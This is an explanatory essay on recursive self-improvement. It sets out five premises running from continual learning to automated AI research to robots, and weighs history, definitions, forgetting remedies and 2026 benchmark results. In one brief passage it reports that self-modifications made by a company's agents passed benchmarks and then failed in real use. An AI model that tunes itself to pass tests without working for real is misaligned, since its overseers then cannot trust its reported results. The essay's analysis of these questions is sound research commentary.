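# Recursive self-improvement as a sequence: from continual learning to automated AI research to robots

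## The argument in three steps and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) says that RSI has only recently begun to look plausible, because AI systems can now write programs, do mathematics and stay on a task for long periods, and that AI companies have begun to pursue it.

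Some people who expect RSI also expect it to happen in a particular order. First come AI systems that keep learning after training, then AI systems that do AI research, and finally robots, which the resulting AI masters without human engineers. They argue roughly as follows. Today's AI systems stop learning when their developers finish training them, but somebody will fix this defect. A system that learns on the job, as a new employee does, will soon learn to do AI research, since most of that work happens on a computer. Each generation of AI will then build a better one that does better research, so progress will no longer depend on how many clever people a company can hire. Robotics remains unsolved only because human engineers find it hard. Controlling a body is another learning problem, and the AI that this process produces will solve it too.

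The second and third steps each contain two separate claims, so the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will learn continually: they will acquire lasting knowledge and skills after the main training run, without losing old abilities.
2. Such systems will be able to do AI research, from choosing questions to judging results, at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost.
3. Automated research will speed up AI progress enough for the speed-up to sustain itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.
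4. The gains will extend to control of the physical world, through robots and other machines.
5. That last step will not need human engineers.

The premises can fail separately. If AI systems take over all of AI research but progress slows because the remaining discoveries are harder, premise 2 is true and premise 3 is false. If robots become very capable because thousands of engineers collect data and repair hardware, premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false. Premise 1 could also be false without weakening the rest of the argument much, if a system that learns nothing after training can still do AI research.

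Most authors defend one or two of the premises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is a prominent recent case for taking RSI seriously. Its evidence about code and experiments is relevant to premises 2 and 3, but the company says in the essay that full RSI has not arrived and is not inevitable.

### How developers make a model

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. In the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text. A program compares the prediction with the actual text, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error slightly, and moves it. This repeats over trillions of words. Later stages use similar adjustments to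 reward the model for following instructions and solving problems. The developers then stop training, and the weights no longer change.

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The model can use information it is given, such as a user's document or notes from an earlier session, but this is closer to looking something up than to acquiring a skill. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, describe this as a gap between AI systems and animals, which learn throughout their lives. They think AI research will probably not become highly automated until the gap closes.

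The trained model's capability depends on algorithms, computing power and data. "Algorithms" here means methods: the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the order in which the model receives its training material. Computing power comes from chips running for weeks or months. Data is what the model learns from.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and there is a way to put a number on this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power that training needs to reach a given level of capability. As a simple yardstick they take the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 better methods had cut the training needed to match it by a factor of 700, which works out at one doubling of efficiency about every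 nine months. (They add that a fuller accounting would also look at what models can do with their predictions, and at whether the gains depend on the size of the model.)

Besides the main training run, computing power is needed for experiments and for running any AI systems that do research. The feedback loop in premise 3 depends mainly on better algorithms. An AI that finds a better training method makes the next model more capable on the same chips, and that model is then better at finding methods. More chips would also help, but changing a training method can take an afternoon, while building a chip factory takes years.

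### What AI researchers do

Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two jobs that overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs, make things run faster and assemble datasets. A typical project might begin with a hunch that some change to the training procedure will help. Someone codes the change, trains two small models, one with it and one without, and compares their errors. If the change helps, someone has to judge whether the gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger, because training one to find out would be very expensive. AI development also requires work that isn't usually called research, such as raising money, hiring, and renting and maintaining hardware.

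Anthropic makes nearly the same division and says its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to pursue. People disagree about how much these gaps matter. Favaro and Clark argue that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that view, automating the engineer's half would be enough for most progress. But premise 2 covers both halves, so a company whose AI runs every experiment while people choose the experiments has not satisfied it.

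### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's term

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line quoted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, set out the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people had to make.

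The three-sentence passage leaves much of the argument implicit. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) explains how the design step repeats. If people designed the first machine, and it is better at designing machines than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it.

The name "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. Cunningham and colleagues trace it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it from 2001 on and may have coined it. He used it in a narrow sense. His example, in a post of that title from his blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2008), is an AI asked to invent a better way to store and retrieve memories. The AI treats this like any other programming problem, but because it uses such a method itself, it can install the improved version in its own code and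 tackle the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky insisted that this differed from humans inventing farming or science, which gave people more knowledge but left their brains as they were. Hanson replied that almost anything looks new or familiar depending on which features one picks out, and that earlier kinds of growth had also made further kinds of growth possible.

At present, a company uses many copies of one model to help build a separate successor, which goes through its own training run. This does not look much like a program editing itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a population of AIs designing the next generation together, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the "self" in RSI means only that the process feeds back into itself.

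### What "unquestionably" leaves out

Even if everything Good says about design is true and each machine builds a better one forever, the sequence can still level off without an explosion. If the first machine is 10% better than the starting point, the second 5% better than the first, the third 2.5% better than the second, and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the starting point.

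So Good needs another premise, about how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Chalmers's version, the proportionality thesis, is that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the unknown quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment and compares it to the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear reactor. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, it was 1.0006, which was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes. In a bomb it might be around 2.3. Yudkowsky uses the analogy to sort opinions about AI into fizzle, steady growth like that of the world economy, and explosion, but says it is not an argument for any of them.

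One reason to expect the returns to fall, given by Hanson, is that people make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad adds that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is evidence against the proportionality thesis, but how strong it is depends on how the gains are measured. Chess strength is usually measured by a rating on which a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

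Yudkowsky's evidence for the other side comes from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous comparable step, so evolving better brains does not seem to have become drastically harder. But natural selection is a very different process from laboratory research. Neither the chess ratings nor the fossils measure how much easier or harder AI research gets as AI improves, which is the subject of premise 3.

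### Four meanings of one term

Cunningham and colleagues complain that people use "RSI" inconsistently, and they propose a table of definitions to replace that usage. The definitions help distinguish four things that often share the name.

**A technology that aids its own improvement.** This is the loosest sense of a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes an input to it. Nearly every technology qualifies, since people use existing tools to make better ones, and AI qualified long ago. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) deliberately uses RSI about this broadly within AI, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out. The definition at the start of this section is equally broad.

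**Full automation of AI research.** Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, even though a company might still employ people because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

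**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI progress keeps speeding up without anyone adding researchers or chips. The percentage growth rate itself has to rise, so steady exponential growth does not count. Full automation does not guarantee this acceleration, for the reason that Good overlooked. Nor is full automation strictly required, since a fixed human staff could remain involved while progress speeds up. The claim in premise 3 is self-sustaining acceleration and nothing stronger.

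**Growth without limit.** Some economists use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, to mean that capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Those who use such models think the curve could fit for a while before something stops it. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite at every date, so even permanent acceleration does not imply an explosion in this strict sense. Good's own use of "explosion" was vaguer and required only that machines become far more intelligent than people.

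An optimising compiler fits the loosest meaning of recursive self-improvement because it can aid its own improvement. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code and produce a faster version of itself. In the example from Yudkowsky's 2008 post, the compiler gains perhaps 50% in speed once and then never improves again, because the faster version applies the same optimisations as the slower one and a second pass returns the same program. People devised those optimisations and would have to devise any new ones, so compiler research has not been automated. The progress also stops after one round, so it neither accelerates nor continues without limit.

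The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is increasingly used loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) points out that people who build software agents now apply it to loops that rewrite a model's prompts, tools and stored notes without changing the model itself. Such a loop can be useful, but an announcement that a system has achieved RSI may not be evidence for any of the five premises.

### One company's roadmap

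Companies also publish such sequences, as the Tokyo firm Sakana AI did when it announced a laboratory devoted to RSI. The first phase is to build models designed from the start to act as agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of chatting. In the second phase, these models become an "AI Scientist" that does research from beginning to end. In the third, AI agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, which starts a cycle of self-upgrading. The fourth phase concerns who benefits. Sakana AI believes the cycle can run on modest computing power, so countries without giant data centres could build the AI they need.

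This is a clear example of sequence thinking, since each phase supplies the tool for the next. It covers premise 2 but only part of premise 3. Sakana AI speaks of "exponentially improving AI", which at a constant rate would fall short of self-sustaining acceleration, and the results it lists do not show whether returns diminish. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is an agent that rewrote its own code and raised its score on a software repair test by 30 percentage points. That is the total gain across many versions, so it does not show whether later rounds brought as much as earlier ones. The company also reports self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use.

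The plan has no separate phase for continual learning (premise 1) or robots (premises 4 and 5), so those three premises are missing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues that comes a little closer. The scale runs from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement, and it names AI with a body as one application.

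## How AI systems learn after training

Premise 1 requires a system that learns continually. Such a system does better on later work because of earlier work, keeps the improvement, and can still do what it could do before.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, puts the idea into symbols. At stage n a learner consists of its weights, θ, and whatever it has saved outside them, s, such as notes. An update rule U takes both, together with new experience e, and returns a new pair:

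$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

So learning can change the weights, the saved material or both. Researchers disagree about whether changing the saved material alone should count. *Continual Learning Exam* accepts it, while Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), requires the new knowledge to go into the weights. Many AI agents already learn continually by the looser definition, though not well, but agents that only keep notes don't meet Yang's. Premise 1 doesn't specify where the knowledge must be stored, so it matters how much a system can improve with fixed weights and good notes.

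### Context, notes, retrieval and retraining

A model's context is the text it reads before producing each word, made up of the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Models can learn a lot from their context, for instance by inferring a pattern from a few examples, but they lose what they learned when the conversation ends. In a long conversation they can lose it sooner, because the context has a limited size and the software compresses older parts to make room. In slides for a thesis defence, Yang (2026) gives the example of something discussed at turn 20 of a conversation, which a person still dimly remembers at turn 100 but a model has lost in the compression.

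Written notes last longer. An agent might save a line such as "this client writes the day before the month". The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions, then puts that line back into the context next time. This meets the looser definition if it works, which requires the model to write down the right thing, the harness to bring it back at the right moment, and the model to act on it.

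Retrieval applies the same mechanism to documents the agent may not have written. A program searches a collection and pastes the most relevant passages into the context. The model can then answer questions about a manual it was not trained on, but it has not learned from experience and will need the same passages each time it answers those questions.

Periodic retraining makes lasting changes to a model's weights. The developer collects the data, runs the training and releases a new version. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes a very fast version of this process. The company, which makes a code editor, turns users' interactions with its coding model into a training signal and produces new weights every five hours. Its engineers still run the process, and the model can still lose old abilities, although from outside the process looks a lot like continual learning.

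### Yang's three conditions

Yang wants to define an AI that can improve itself better than its makers can improve it. The thesis treats training as a learning algorithm applied to a training signal, such as human-written text, and sets three conditions:

1. After its first long stage of training, the system keeps taking new knowledge into its weights without catastrophically forgetting what it could already do.
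2. It generates its own training signal, and learning from that signal improves it beyond what human-made signals provide.
3. It decides for itself which learning algorithm to use.

Each condition takes another job away from people. A system can keep new knowledge in its weights while engineers choose every document and write all the training code. Once it generates its own signal, it no longer needs them as a source of data. If it also chooses the algorithm, it has taken over much of what AI researchers do, which brings it close to premise 2. (The order is not strictly logical. An AI could design learning algorithms for other models while its own weights never changed.)

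Yang tested each condition in a separate experiment. In the first, Yang tried to teach a small open model the contents of 265 little-known books and articles. Models learn poorly from a small body of text, so Yang had GPT-4 list the people, places and things in each document and write new passages about how they relate. This produced 455 million tokens (words or word fragments), about 250 times the length of the originals. After training on them, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly without access to the books, up from 39.5%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages with a retrieval tool, and the trained model scored 62.6% with the same tool. At least for questions of fact, retrieval worked better than training alone, and combining the two added only about two points.

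GPT-4 was much more capable than the model it taught, so the gain could have come from the teacher. Yang's next experiment used no teacher. A model trained on a fixed pool of text learned to write one document from another on a related topic, then generated many new documents. Yang then trained a new model on both the real and the generated text. With 3 billion weights, the new model gained about 43% of the improvement that twenty times as much real text would have brought, and with 6 billion it gained about 58%. In the last experiment, AI systems proposed and tested changes to two small training programs. They narrowly beat the best human result on one and fell far short of it on the other. No single system met all three conditions.

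### Why new learning damages old learning

In 1989, researchers found that training a neural network on a new task could erase what it had learned from earlier ones. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting, and even a model with two weights can show it.

The model has two weights, a and b. It takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs ax + by. Training on an old task has left both weights at 1. In the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. The model outputs 2, so its squared error is 0. In a new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model outputs 1, so its squared error is 4.

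How far a training step moves each weight depends on the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when that weight changes slightly. The new task multiplies b by zero, so only a moves. With a step size of 0.25, a goes from 1 to 2. The model now outputs 2 on the new task, and the error falls from 4 to 1. On the old task it now outputs 3, and the error rises from 0 to 1. If training continues until the error on the new task is zero, a reaches 3 and the error on the old task reaches 4.

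The model is large enough to get both tasks exactly right, with a = 3 and b = −1. Training on the new task alone never finds that solution because it never changes b. Large models also have many weights that contribute to several abilities at once. This sharing does less harm in the main training run, where examples of all kinds are mixed together and training on each kind corrects the damage done by the others. But on the job, robots and office assistants alike tend to get experience one subject at a time.

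### Remedies for forgetting

Most of the standard remedies for large networks go back to work from 2016 and 2017.

**Replaying old data.** The simplest remedy is to keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones. If every training step in the two-weight model also includes the old example, the two errors together push a up and b down until they reach 3 and −1. Yang did this when training the model on the 265 books, mixing in some of the general text from its original training. Replay takes extra computing and requires access to the old data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at the engineering company Bosch where replay is often infeasible because the machines produce too much sensor data to store and retrain on. Over five years, the models had to adapt to 25 product configurations while still working on the earlier ones. Continual learning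 methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on the new data. These are narrow prediction models, though, and a language model has far more to preserve.

**Penalising changes to important weights.** Another approach keeps no old examples, only a record of which weights mattered for them. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

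$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old training, and F_i estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight. The number λ sets how much protection the old task gets. The penalty for moving a weight away from its old value grows with F_i, so weights with F_i near zero can move freely.

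In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old task, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 2, training settles at a = 2 and b = 1, with an error of 1 on each task. This is better than errors of 0 and 4, but it isn't the perfect solution. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it discourages raising a by 2 and lowering b by 2, even though making both changes together would leave the old answer unchanged. Tracking pairs of weights would fix this in the example, but a model with a billion weights has about half a quintillion pairs.

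**Small add-on modules.** Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small module of extra ones. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common method, the model replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where W stays fixed, B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, so what the model knew at the start is protected, but later lessons can still overwrite earlier ones inside the module. Giving each subject its own module avoids this, but the system then has to choose the right module each time, and lessons from different subjects don't combine.

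**Updating weights at the time of use.** In test-time training, a system builds a small training set from the task, takes a few gradient steps on it and then answers. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) notes that the strongest systems on this benchmark adapt in this way and then discard the update. Discarding it protects old abilities, but learning does not accumulate from one task to the next. A system that kept its updates would be learning continually, and would again risk losing old abilities.

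None of these remedies has solved the problem of forgetting. Lenton and colleagues cite reports that models forget less when they learn by reinforcement from their own attempts than when they imitate supplied answers, but also a 2026 finding that reinforcement learning still causes severe forgetting over a sequence of tasks.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, handed part of the work of retraining to the model itself. They compare their method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook. For learning facts it works like this:

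1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. A program trains a LoRA module on that text.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this for several self-edits and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best score.

The first three steps change what the model knows, and the last makes it better at writing training material. Zweiger and colleagues found standard reinforcement learning algorithms unstable here, so they used a simpler method that keeps the good self-edits and trains the model to imitate them.

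They tested a model with 7 billion weights on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without access to the passage, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage plus the model's own text, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
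| Passage plus text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. After two rounds of practice, the model produced better material than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but further rounds brought diminishing returns.

In a second test, on ARC puzzles, the model chose its self-edit from a set of options covering which rotations or reflections of the examples to train on, how large the training steps should be, and how many passes to make. Practice raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. But the researchers had picked the eight test puzzles because a very small model could solve them with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all eight.

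When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. They had not included anything to prevent this forgetting. Each trial of a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it meant training and testing a whole model. The method also needed a ready-made set of questions for every passage.

So SEAL does not meet Yang's first condition. It partly meets the second, because it writes its own training text, but the questions used to judge that text come from outside. Its choice of algorithm is limited to adjusting a few settings. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (January 2026), defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system updates itself. In principle this could be arbitrary code, but in practice the paper keeps to training data and settings, as SEAL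 did.

### Notes against weights in 2026

A strong model can score well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. To isolate the effect of learning, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) ran each system in *Continual Learning Bench* twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They report the difference as a share of the room for improvement. If a system scores 40 out of 100 when it starts afresh and 55 with its experience, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

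The tasks come from six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats. A system that learns well works out the conventions early and needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system learned becomes wrong. Many systems kept relying on early wrong assumptions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

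Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the entire history kept in its context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history, 20.2% with a memory tool called Mem0, and 8.6% with ACE, another memory system that cost more than three times as much to run. So elaborate memory at best matched keeping the full history, and often did worse. However, the longest of these series had only 90 problems, and a year of work would not fit in a context window. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes weights.

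*Continual-ARC*, from November 2026, measures learning stored in notes and learning stored in weights on the same scale. A learner works through 200 puzzles built from 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid, so the learner benefits from remembering the rule rather than the answer. It receives one penalty point for each wrong answer or extra demonstration, and sixteen for each puzzle it fails to solve. Lenton and colleagues then freeze the learner and test it on new puzzles, some with familiar rules and some with new ones. The score is the percentage reduction in penalty points compared with a copy that keeps nothing between puzzles.

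| What the learner keeps | Model | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations it has paid for | Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| Its own notes | Qwen3.5-9B | −1% | −1% |
| Its own notes, with expert instructions | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

In the last column, only the 29% is clearly different from zero. Notes did not make any model better at unfamiliar puzzles in this experiment, though they can be excellent for remembering.

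Even for remembering, the notes often failed for mundane reasons. GLM wrote down every rule, but its harness displayed only six notes at a time and chose them before the puzzle was known, so the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 occasions. GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, made no measurable savings in any of three harnesses. In one of them, notes lasted beyond the session only if the model marked them as global, which it never did. When Lenton and colleagues told it exactly what to store, it saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules. Better harnesses and better judgement could fix such failures without changing the weights.

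The result on new rules is a stronger challenge to the case for notes. Between puzzles, training updated Qwen's weights so that it imitated how GLM would have handled the situations Qwen had reached. Qwen solved 13 to 26 of the 100 puzzles with new rules before training and 47 to 52 afterwards. The untrained model solved 31 without a harness, so part of the gain, but less than half, came from learning to operate the harness.

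This evidence is limited. The learner was small, the puzzles were the easiest of three sets, and the tests covered only puzzles, so they would have missed any damage to other abilities. Most importantly, Qwen had a stronger teacher with expert instructions, and the methods Lenton and colleagues tried without a teacher failed. The experiment supports the claim that changing weights can produce skills that notes do not, but not that a company's best model, which has no stronger model to learn from, could do this for itself.

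*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from September, takes a similar view of the wider field. Existing systems can retain useful changes, and in limited settings they can improve how they produce later ones, but nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### What deployed systems do

As of late 2026, leading commercial agents learn from their work through memory files and context, while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as following predefined routines for saving memories and skills, with some choice about what to keep and reuse. It places both agents on the lowest of five tiers of continual learning, with early signs of the second. Research on a problem set by someone else belongs to the fourth tier.

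*Continual Learning Exam* is also the broadest recent test of how such agents perform over long stretches of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from 89 occupations, each with five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes that an old processor design lacks, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, checks security, and writes a notice for customers. The agents kept their notes across all 120 tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

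Across all 17 combinations of model and harness, the median agent passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five in about 9.5% of tasks, so the drop does not by itself show that agents did worse on later assignments. Later assignments also have longer checklists, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning. This cannot be determined from the benchmark, because it has no comparison run in which the agents lose their notes between tasks. The benchmark is a better guide than *Continual-ARC* to whether today's agents can do long, connected work, but a worse test of learning.

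Researchers have started running the same kind of test on AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures whether an agent's experience on one machine-learning problem changes how it starts, explores and finishes the next. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports preliminary results on six such problems. Written memory helped on four, made no practical difference on one and hurt on one.

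## Whether automated AI research depends on continual learning

The argument puts continual learning before automated research, but some people who expect automated research think AI systems will take over AI research while they are still poor learners, and then invent better ways to learn. Others think notes, long contexts and frequent retraining will be good enough substitutes for continual learning. A delay to premise 1 would hold up the rest of the sequence only if the argument has the order right.

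### The case that learning comes first

The best-known advocate of this view is Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small editorial jobs, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated them 5 out of 10, and they stayed at that level. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model could improve within a session, but by the next one it had lost what it had learned about his preferences.

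Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. When a student fails, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. However good the instructions become, nobody will play well on the first try, because much of the skill can't be fully put into words.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, applies this general argument about jobs to AI research. One plan is to build a superhuman AI researcher first and have millions of copies work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use Excel and web browsers. This spending would be wasteful if models could soon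 learn such skills on the job, and automating research doesn't require a model that makes good slides.

The conclusion follows only if AI research depends on skills that people acquire by doing it, and that neither the main training run nor written notes can supply. The claim about the training run is doubtful, because a model that has practised on a huge number of programming tasks is not much like a saxophone student who has never played. Patel answers that jobs are too particular for this kind of preparation. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and no one will build a training pipeline for every such task.

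That answer is convincing for biology laboratories but less so for AI companies, which have strong reasons to build training pipelines for their own research and can observe that work all day. AI companies also have customers who use Excel, which would explain why they spend money on training models to use it.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, makes a weaker claim than Patel. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, and he listed continual learning among the candidates. But he defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and a system could lack some of those and still do AI research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck,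 according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

### The case that research comes first

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, follows a fictional company whose model, Agent-2, gets new weights every day. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 do research and help the company find a better form of memory, which stores long lists of numbers instead of text. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, used the same reasoning in a reply to Patel's first essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He argued that once AI takes over programming and then the rest of AI research, progress will be much faster than normal, so a method of learning that seems many years away will arrive soon afterwards. Even in this story, a crude kind of continual learning, which Kokotajlo calls "janky", comes first, and the automated researchers replace it with something better.

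Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a similar plan at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The plan is to make models that are good at coding and AI research, and use them to produce the next generation of models faster. He did not list continual learning as a requirement.

The fullest defence of this order is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It starts from the point when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects the AIs to reach this point because they are numerous, fast and knowledgeable, even though they would still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. They would then try to invent a learning algorithm that needs few examples, and test it on tasks inside a data centre.

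Forethought argues that such an algorithm could work elsewhere even though trained networks cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, because the algorithm is distinct from the networks it trains. AlphaZero, for example, can learn either chess or Go, although a network it has trained on chess can't play Go.

This gives Patel less reason to be incredulous. People can't fly but built aeroplanes, so designers don't need the abilities of the things they design. But Patel could still be right if finding the algorithm takes months of accumulated insight, and Forethought concedes much of this. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. The original paper alone would not have been enough. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Adding the AI's own write-up to the next model's training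 data won't help much, because the next model also needs many examples. So AI might be worse than people at working with the methods it invents, even if it matches them on the methods it inherited. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

It answers that AI can write the missing millions of examples itself, and that companies can improve training methods until the tax disappears. It says it would be surprising if data problems of this kind doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, by which it means very rapid improvement in AI's own research ability. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and if it is too optimistic, premise 2 could come true for a while and then stop being true, because the automated researchers would have changed the field faster than they could learn it.

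Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, expects full automation of AI research before AI matches the best people at learning on the job. AI systems can compensate for slow learning by building practice environments, using enormous amounts of computing power, and spending a lot of resources to learn something once, then sharing it among all copies. Greenblatt's calculation also suggests that human-level learning is harder to achieve than automated AI research. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A system that learned as much as a person from the same data and computing could fit over 3,000 lifetimes into one such run, and would become vastly superhuman almost at once.

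### The case that notes, long contexts and retraining are enough

In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei argued that two existing kinds of learning may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Training gives every copy of a model broad skills, and the context supplies what is specific to the job. A million-token context holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Amodei also thinks there is a good chance that continual learning will be solved within a year or two, but he expects to get most of the way to the "country of geniuses" without it.

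Amodei cites programming as evidence, saying that engineers at Anthropic seldom complain that Claude lacks a year's experience there. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the point, because the model learned the code by reading it, while a new engineer takes six months to learn it.

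AI research is closer to programming than to playing the saxophone, since most of it leaves code, logs and results behind, but it leaves less of a record of the reasons for decisions. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the explanation was lost when the software summarised the session. Failed experiments can also be missing from the code, though knowing what failed is a large part of an experienced researcher's knowledge.

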